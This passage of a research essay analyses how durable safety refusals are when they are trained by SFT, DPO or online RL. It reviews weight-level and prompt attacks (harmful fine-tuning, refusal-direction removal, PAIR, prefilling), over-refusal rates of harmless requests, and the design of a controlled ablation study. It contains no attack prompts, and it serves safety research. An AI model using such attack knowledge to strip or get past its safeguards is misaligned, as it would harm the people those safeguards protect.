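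Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses, independently each time. After 392 attempts per request, the model's ASR would be 98%. In practice the errors would tend to cluster on certain requests, so the ASR would be lower, but it could still be far from zero.

Scoring an attack as successful if any attempt works is reasonable when measuring what a patient attacker could get. Both models should face the same number of attempts, and a person should check the responses that decide the result. The same applies to attacks that try many settings, as in Kuo and colleagues' tests of abliteration.

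### Refusal, compliance and useful harm

An attack can stop a model from refusing without making it useful to the attacker. A model badly damaged by fine-tuning may answer every request with nonsense, and a judge that checks only for refusals would give it the worst possible safety score.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured usefulness by making models refuse questions with known answers. They used a system prompt or SFT to make Llama 3.1 models refuse maths or biology questions, attacked the models, and checked whether the answers were correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack loses:

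tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of answers after the attack) / original accuracy

If a model originally got 90% of the questions right and only 9% of its answers after the attack are right, the tax is 0.9. The 9% figure excludes refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers the attack obtains.

Attacks that were similarly good at getting past refusals reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts. PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, reduced accuracy on school maths problems by up to 91%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it very little. The model therefore still had the ability after safety training, but some attacks failed to bring it out.

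An SFT model and an RL model could differ in the same way after an attack on their weights, as in this invented example.

| Response after the attack | SFT model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 10% | 30% |
| Complies, but the answer is useless | 50% | 10% |
| Gives useful harmful help | 40% | 60% |

The RL model has kept more of its refusals, but the SFT model gives less dangerous help. A researcher studying which method makes refusals last would compare the top row, while a regulator worried about misuse would care more about the bottom row.

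Common scoring rules fall between these rows. Human labelers in the Coin Flip audit counted compliance as harmful even if the instructions would have failed in practice. StrongREJECT takes off points for vague or unconvincing answers, but a convincing answer can still be wrong.

Differences in refusal are also a poor guide to how dangerous the remaining answers are. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared four released models on a Chinese safety benchmark. Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe responses 2.6 times as often as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (28.4% against 11.1%), but it gave highly actionable ones 4.4 times as often (18.6% against 4.2%). Refusal rates alone didn't explain how the four models ranked.

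TamperBench's limit on lost ability excludes the most damaged models, but that limit also depends on how ability is scored. The defended model TAR gave no letter in 22% of its answers to the multiple-choice test, and the automatic marker counted those answers as wrong. Having a language model mark the full answers instead raised TAR's score from 18% to 24%. For most other models, the two methods gave nearly the same scores.

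The limit is also based on a general test, but an attacker may care about only one subject. In TamperBench, changes in the general score were uncorrelated with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. An attacked model could therefore stay within the limit but lose the knowledge that would make it dangerous.

Reporting refusals separately helps show why models' harmfulness scores differ. After malicious attacks, TAR still refused 38% of requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. TAR's lower harmfulness score therefore reflects some surviving refusals as well as its weaker abilities.

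### Requests that aren't harmful

Some test sets include requests that a safe model should answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from the study of 17 attacks. Before any attack, models in that study complied with 31% to 52% of them, and with up to 94% in some categories. One request in the adult content category was for tips on using adult dating apps.

They also compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Several asked only whether the model was able to do something. In the study's example outputs, Llama 3 refused the one clear violation.

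Harmless requests in the test set distort durability scores even if the judge detects compliance perfectly. Suppose 30 of 100 test requests are harmless and the model always answers them. If it refuses all 70 harmful requests, its score before the attack is 0.30. An attack that makes it comply with 60% of the harmful requests raises the score to 0.72, a rise of 0.42 instead of 0.60.

The distortion can also favour one training method. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the SFT version of Llama refused harmless requests 16 percentage points more often than the DPO version. On a test set with 30% harmless requests, that difference alone would make the SFT version look almost 5 percentage points safer.

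## What a clean ablation would require

A clean ablation would change only the training method and keep everything else fixed. Researchers would train copies of one model with SFT, DPO and online RL, attack every copy in the same ways, and repeat this enough times to tell a real difference from chance. Existing studies do parts of this. Most of the remaining work requires care and computing power, but a few design choices have no neutral option.

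### The starting model

The experiment should use several base models whose developers have published their pretraining data, because even a small undisclosed difference can matter. *Similar Models Learn Differently* includes a check on Pythia, an older, fully documented base model. The researchers continued pretraining one checkpoint on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety-related text, then applied the same SFT and DPO to both branches. In a related test, two such branches went through the same GRPO training on an arithmetic puzzle, and the branch pretrained further on safety-related text lost far less of its refusal behaviour.

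If every copy starts from the same checkpoint, hidden safety text can't favour one method within a base model. It can still change the size of the difference between methods, so one base model isn't enough. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 have public data, but they come from the same institute and were probably built in many of the same ways, so a third model from elsewhere would add more than another OLMo.

A raw base model often continues the text of a request instead of answering it, so each base model should get a short round of SFT on harmless instructions, with any refusals removed from the data. The resulting checkpoint is the common starting point.

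Online RL can reward refusals only if the model sometimes produces them. If the checkpoint refuses 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses to a harmful request has only about a 15% chance of containing a refusal. At a refusal rate of 10%, the chance is about 81%. Researchers could add a few refusals to the shared SFT data to get RL started. The comparison would stay fair because every copy would have learned from them, but it would then measure what each method adds to a small amount of safety SFT.

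### Four training conditions

The experiment branches from this checkpoint into four conditions, usually called arms. All four use the same pool of prompts. The three safety arms also use the same set of response pairs, each containing a better and a worse response to the same prompt.

| Arm | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| SFT | The better response in each pair |
| DPO | Both responses in each pair |
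| Online RL | Its own responses to the same prompts, scored by a reward model fitted to the same pairs |
| Control | The same amount of extra training on harmless prompts, with no safety signal |

The safety responses need a common source. In one SFT experiment by Zhang and colleagues, changing only the wording of these responses moved the harmful response rate by 19 points, as much as many differences that people attribute to methods. The same paper concludes that DPO makes models safer than SFT does before any further training, but the two methods used different safety datasets. The SFT runs also started from base models, while the DPO runs started from models that already followed instructions.

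The best source of training responses is probably the shared checkpoint. Researchers can sample several responses to each prompt and have people or a single grader pick the better and worse ones. Responses from a finished chat model would pass on some of that model's alignment training to the SFT and DPO arms.

Fitting the reward model to the same pairs has a theoretical advantage as well. A reward model r normally learns by minimising

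−log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

where σ converts the difference in reward into a probability that the better response wins. The ideal result of RL with a KL penalty, derived earlier, was π* = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the reward model's loss cancels the Z terms, because both responses answer the same prompt, and leaves the DPO loss. With the same β and unlimited data covering all responses, DPO and RL would therefore have the same optimal model. If their refusals differ in durability, the cause must be which responses each method trains on, how well the reward model scores responses outside its training data, or where training stops. SFT has a different target because it trains the model to copy the better responses.

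The control shows how much of any result comes from extra training alone. It also shows what the attack does to a model with few refusals to remove, which helps separate lost safeguards from changes in the model's ability to answer. One control can't match all three methods, because extra SFT on harmless answers isn't the same treatment as extra RL for helpfulness. A fuller version would have a control for each method, for six arms in total.

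Researchers have to check that each method worked before they attack the models. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to teach refusals with DPO. In one, the training metrics were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The metrics measured whether the model preferred one given response to another, and a model can learn that preference without ever starting a refusal on its own. An attack on this model would have caused almost no loss of refusals because the model wasn't refusing in the first place.

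### What can't be made equal

DPO learns from rejected responses and SFT doesn't. DPO needs them to compare with the preferred responses, while SFT could only imitate them. Because they are part of the method, the comparison should keep them in DPO's training data and state the difference plainly.

Online RL also generates its own training data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used the same amount of labelled data for both methods, but PPO also trained on responses that the model generated during training. Two extra arms would help explain any advantage for RL. One would run SFT from the original checkpoint on the highly rewarded responses from an RL run. If that model's refusals last as long as the RL model's, the advantage probably comes from the responses rather than the RL updates. The other would run DPO on pairs sampled from the model as it trains, which gives DPO up-to-date data without changing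 its loss.

Even if the arms use the same prompts and pairs, researchers have to decide how long to train each one. They could match the arms on compute, KL divergence from the checkpoint, or refusal rate before the attack. The numbers in the next table are invented, and compute is in arbitrary units.

| Training | Compute | KL divergence | Refusals before attack | ASR after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
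| SFT, light | 1 | 4 | 85% | 70% |
| SFT, medium | 3 | 10 | 95% | 55% |
| SFT, heavy | 9 | 25 | 99% | 40% |
| Online RL, light | 9 | 2 | 85% | 70% |
| Online RL, medium | 27 | 4 | 95% | 55% |
| Online RL, heavy | 81 | 10 | 99% | 40% |

With 9 units of compute each, SFT wins by 30 points. At a KL divergence of 4 or 10, RL wins by 15 points. At equal refusal rates, the methods tie. None of these results is wrong, because they answer different questions:

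- Matching compute shows which method gives more durable safety for a fixed training budget.
- Matching KL divergence shows whether the method matters apart from how far it moves the model. If distance is a mediator, this removes part of the effect.
- Matching refusal rates shows whether models that look equally safe at release will hold up equally well.

Compute is the hardest factor to match in practice. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, training a 13-billion-parameter model took 9 hours with DPO and 3 days with PPO, plus about 10 hours for PPO's reward model. Matching compute would mean running DPO roughly nine times as long, which might damage the model, or stopping PPO after a small part of its normal run.

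Refusal rates are easy to match but are uninformative near 100%, where weakly and strongly trained refusals look alike. It is better to match at a lower rate, such as 90%, or to compare the probabilities the models assign to refusing.

I would not expect researchers to agree on one kind of matching, and they don't have to.

If researchers run each method at three or more strengths, from light to heavy, they can plot harmfulness after the attack against compute, KL divergence and starting refusal rate, and readers can make whichever comparison they need. A single run of each method doesn't allow those comparisons. In the invented example, a paper with only the two medium runs would report a tie, while one with heavy SFT and light RL would report a large win for SFT.

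Each point on these curves also needs measures of general ability and over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for safety in several ways and tested it on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The base model refused 6% of them, the ORPO version 34%, and the SFT version 60%. A model that refuses more than half of such requests may still refuse often after an attack, but few developers would release it.

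### Attacks and scoring

The attacks should include harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning, removal of the refusal direction, and at least one attack on the prompt, such as prefilling. For harmful fine-tuning, the attacker should use both SFT and a preference method, in case each is best at undoing safety trained with the same kind of method.

Measuring at many points along each attack matters because differences can appear late. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on harmless tasks with six training objectives. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the models were about equally easy to jailbreak. They report clear differences only at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens. In a fast harmful attack, a gap could instead appear in the first few steps and soon close.

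Researchers should run the attack on each model at one fixed setting and again after a search over settings. They should use the same number of search trials for every model, choose the best setting on one set of requests, and report its result on another.

The scores vary even when the model doesn't change. *The Instability of Safety* found that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of them.

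Random sampling causes much of the flipping between refusal and compliance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a flip rate of 7.8% at the most deterministic setting and 19.4% at a common, more random one. Nguyen and colleagues ran one of their models twice on 256 harmless prompts, with the same hardware and software and no random sampling, and 18 answers still changed from refusal to compliance. Sampling several answers per request would keep this noise from being mistaken for an effect of training.

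Measuring over-refusal requires a different judge from measuring harmfulness. Llama Guard detects unsafe content, and a refusal is safe, so it correctly leaves refusals unflagged. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, Llama Guard therefore gave the SFT version of Gemma 2 a refusal rate of 0% on harmless requests, while a search for refusal phrases gave 36%.

Human labelers should check the harmfulness judge separately for each arm, before and after the attack. Checking 200 responses before the attack and 200 after, for each of 4 arms on 3 base models, takes 4,800 labels, fewer than the Coin Flip audit collected. If 100 of the 200 responses in a set are harmful and the judge catches 90 of them, the standard error of its true positive rate is about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to expose a badly biased judge, but not to determine whether a gap of two or three points between methods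 is real.

Finally, before the main runs, the researchers should write down which attack, budget and score will decide the result, which arms they will compare, and which runs they will exclude. Without such a plan, it is easy to find a difference by chance. For example, three comparisons between methods under four attacks make 12 tests. If the methods don't differ and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

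The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) applied it to 19 variants of DPO, each trained five times on maths problems. The best variant beat ordinary DPO by 4.1 points, with a p-value of 0.013. That would count as significant in a paper about that variant alone, but it is above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

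### How many models it takes

Three base models, four arms, three strengths and five random seeds make 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 180 models before any attack. Running two fine-tuning attacks on each model, and searching 40 settings per attack as TamperBench did, would add 14,400 runs.

Five seeds may also be too few. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and models that differ only in their seeds can end up with different scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of s, and the true gap between two methods is d, the number of seeds needed per arm is roughly

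n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s/d)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With s = 8 points and d = 10 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 0.64, or about 10. Ten seeds would double the experiment to 360 models. With five seeds, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. After correcting for 12 tests, detecting a 10-point gap would take about 18 seeds.

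A standard deviation of 8 points may be realistic in some set-ups, but most published figures are lower. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seeds gave harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. If such scores are normally distributed, that 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Zhang and colleagues' harmful response rates after harmless fine-tuning had standard deviations of at most about 2.5 points, though each came from only three seeds. *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, reports standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.6 points, but these were measured before any attempt to remove the model's safety.

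If the standard deviation is 4 points, the formula gives three seeds per arm for a 10-point gap, and four would be safer because the formula underestimates the number needed when samples are very small. But Qi, Wei and colleagues found that changing an attack's seed could change whether a defence appeared to work. A standard deviation of 8 points is therefore a cautious guess, and a pilot could measure the actual value.

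Li's study also shows how easily researchers can overestimate what a few seeds can detect. It states that five seeds could detect gaps of one point or more with 80% power. But ordinary DPO's results varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so by the formula above, five seeds could reliably detect only gaps of about 4 points or more.

Changing the seed doesn't always change the training. Li found that a standard software component ignored the seed, so every run trained on the examples in the same order. Three DPO runs with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18%, which wrongly suggested that DPO doesn't vary between seeds. After Li fixed the problem and retrained, the average was 49.08%, with a standard deviation of 0.61. Comparing the weights of two finished runs is enough to catch this problem.

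Repeating the attack takes less compute than training more models, and it removes part of the noise. Suppose the 8 points combine a standard deviation of 6 from safety training and 5.3 from the attack. Attacking every model four times and averaging the results would lower the total to about 6.6 and the number of seeds needed from 10 to 7. Each further repeat helps less, because repeats can't remove the variation from safety training.

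As with model families, more seeds can't make up for too few base models. If the true difference between SFT and RL varies between base models with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average over three base models has a standard error of at least 4.6 points. With so few, it makes more sense to report the difference for each than to claim a precise average for language models in general.

A staged version would cost less:

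| Stage | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1 small base × 4 arms × 1 strength × 3 seeds = 12 | Check that each method teaches refusals, measure variation between seeds, and choose attack budgets |
| Curves | 1 larger base × 4 arms × 3 strengths × 2 seeds = 24 | Find out how durability changes with training strength |
| Main test | 3 bases × 4 arms × 1 strength × 10 seeds = 120 | Test the planned comparisons |

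This reduces the number of models from 360 to 156. The main test needs new seeds and new test requests, because the researchers will have used the earlier results to choose the training strength. They give up the full curves on two of the three base models, so they would not know whether the result on those two depends on training strength.

Training small models can be inexpensive. Li's roughly 240 runs, on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, took about 235 hours on a single high-end GPU and cost about $705. But those runs were short, and few used online RL, which took about six times as long as SFT at 1.5 billion parameters. If each safety-trained model were then attacked thoroughly, the attacks would probably cost more than the training.

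### How close existing studies come

Three studies come close to parts of this design, but none tests how well refusals installed by SFT, DPO and online RL survive an attack on the weights.

| Study | What it varies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | DPO or PPO after the same SFT | Removal attacks, and RL in place of SFT |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | The later training that wears safety down | The training that installs safety |
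| Nguyen and colleagues | SFT, SFT with reasoning, or ORPO from a base model | Online RL, and attacks that fine-tune the weights |

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* best separates method from data. The researchers started from one SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. For PPO, they fitted the reward model to the same pairs that DPO used and took the prompts from the same dataset. They also tuned each method's settings separately in pilot runs.

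PPO scored 0.7 points higher overall and 2.3 points higher on safety. The safety score combined a test of toxic language with a test of refusing the right requests, and the results for each dataset change how these scores should be interpreted.

| Preference data | Safety after DPO | Safety after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 |
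| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO's whole safety advantage comes from Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by volunteers who apparently often preferred toxic answers. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points worse on average. The SFT model had started at 91.8, so neither method added much safety. Training on Chatbot Arena made the model less safe with both methods, but PPO reduced safety less. This result is about how PPO responds to bad preference data, and it comes from one dataset and apparently one run per method.

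The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. With DPO, safety ranged from 58.1 to 93.4 across the datasets tested.

The study isolates how replacing DPO with PPO after SFT changes scores before any attack. Because the researchers released their models, someone could now attack the DPO and PPO versions for each dataset and get a first estimate of the difference in durability without training anything. This would be little help in comparing SFT with RL, since all of these models had already learned to refuse during SFT.

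Vennemeyer and colleagues ask a different question, although their title could suggest otherwise. They took finished chat models, which developers had already trained to refuse, and varied the objective of the later fine-tuning. They kept the learning rate, the number of tokens and the size of the LoRA adapters the same for every objective. This isolates how a customer's choice of fine-tuning method affects the safety a developer has already installed.

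Even on that question, the comparison isn't entirely fair. For DPO and ORPO, the researchers included unsafe answers among the rejected responses, which gave both methods a safety signal that SFT lacked. After training on maths problems, ORPO had the lowest average ASR at 6.8%, compared with 8.5% for SFT and 9.1% for DPO. The unsafe rejected answers may have helped ORPO, although DPO had them too and did no better than SFT.

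The averages also show smaller differences than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports that the objectives differ sharply at larger budgets and that ORPO and a KL penalty both reduce the damage. On maths, the KL penalty had the highest average ASR of the six objectives, at 11.5%. On the other three tasks, all six averages fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping error margins. These figures average over all training lengths, so they can hide differences that appear late in training, but they give little support for a general ranking. The researchers tested only attacks on the prompt.

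Nguyen and colleagues compared safety training methods on three base models, which avoids inheriting a developer's alignment training. They used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes for each method. On direct and disguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT, ORPO reduced the ASR to much lower levels than SFT did on Llama (1.2% against 34.3%) and Gemma (0% against 31.0%), and to a somewhat lower level on Qwen3 (3.8% against 7.4%).

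The training data is only partly matched, although the paper describes it as matched. Both SFT versions were trained on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so the researchers built a set of 11,179 prompts from the original BeaverTails data. ORPO therefore seems to have had almost three times as many safety prompts and few or no ordinary ones. It also had fewer updates, about 260 compared with 470. The large gap on Llama and Gemma could come from the objective, the rejected responses or the additional safety data.

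Online RL was deliberately left out, on the grounds that a method that generates its own data would confound a comparison of objectives. That is reasonable if the question is what a loss function does with fixed data. But for a developer choosing between methods, generating new data is part of online RL, and leaving online RL out removes the comparison that most people care about.

The paper's closest test to removing safety changed the internal states of the ORPO version of Gemma to make it refuse less. Over-refusal fell from 31.2% to 20.4%, while the attack success rate rose only slightly. This suggests that some of the model's refusals of harmless requests can be removed without losing its refusals of harmful ones. There was no equivalent test on the SFT version, so the result doesn't show which method's refusals are harder to remove.

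### Would the result apply to production models?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that the experiment is worth running. Commercial developers train much larger models through many stages, with far more data and tuning. A difference between SFT and RL on a 7-billion-parameter model with one round of safety training might vanish or reverse in that setting.

Li's results give this worry some support. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.0% after online RL, 54.4% after SFT, 49.1% after DPO and 38.7% after SimPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. At 7 billion parameters, the last three reversed order, with SimPO at 85.8%, DPO at 83.9% and SFT at 76.4%.

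Part of that reversal comes from the scoring, because the main score counted only answers in the required format. At 7 billion parameters, a more lenient rule for finding the answer lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points to about 80.9% and raises SFT's by 3.9 points to about 80.3%. So SimPO did catch up with SFT as the models grew, but most of its lead at the larger size came from better formatting. Li also ran no online RL above 1.5 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether RL's advantage over SFT survives at larger sizes.

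In the staged design, the small pilot should therefore test the procedure, not decide which method is better. Running the main comparison at two or three sizes within one model family would show whether the gap between methods shrinks, grows or changes sign as models get larger. A trend over three sizes is still weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger, but it is better than a result at one size.

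The number of stages is a separate problem, which researchers can study directly by replacing only one stage of an open recipe such as OLMo's. For example, they could replace the DPO stage with more SFT on the preferred responses, run the other stages as usual, and attack the final models from both the original and modified recipes. The published stage checkpoints don't include a model trained with such a replacement.

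A stage replacement is closer to the decision a developer makes, but it is harder to interpret. If the two final models are equally durable, later training may have erased a real difference, or there may never have been one. The clean experiment can help distinguish these cases. If it finds a 15-point advantage for one method and the stage replacement finds none, the researchers can attack the open model after each later stage to find which one removes the advantage.
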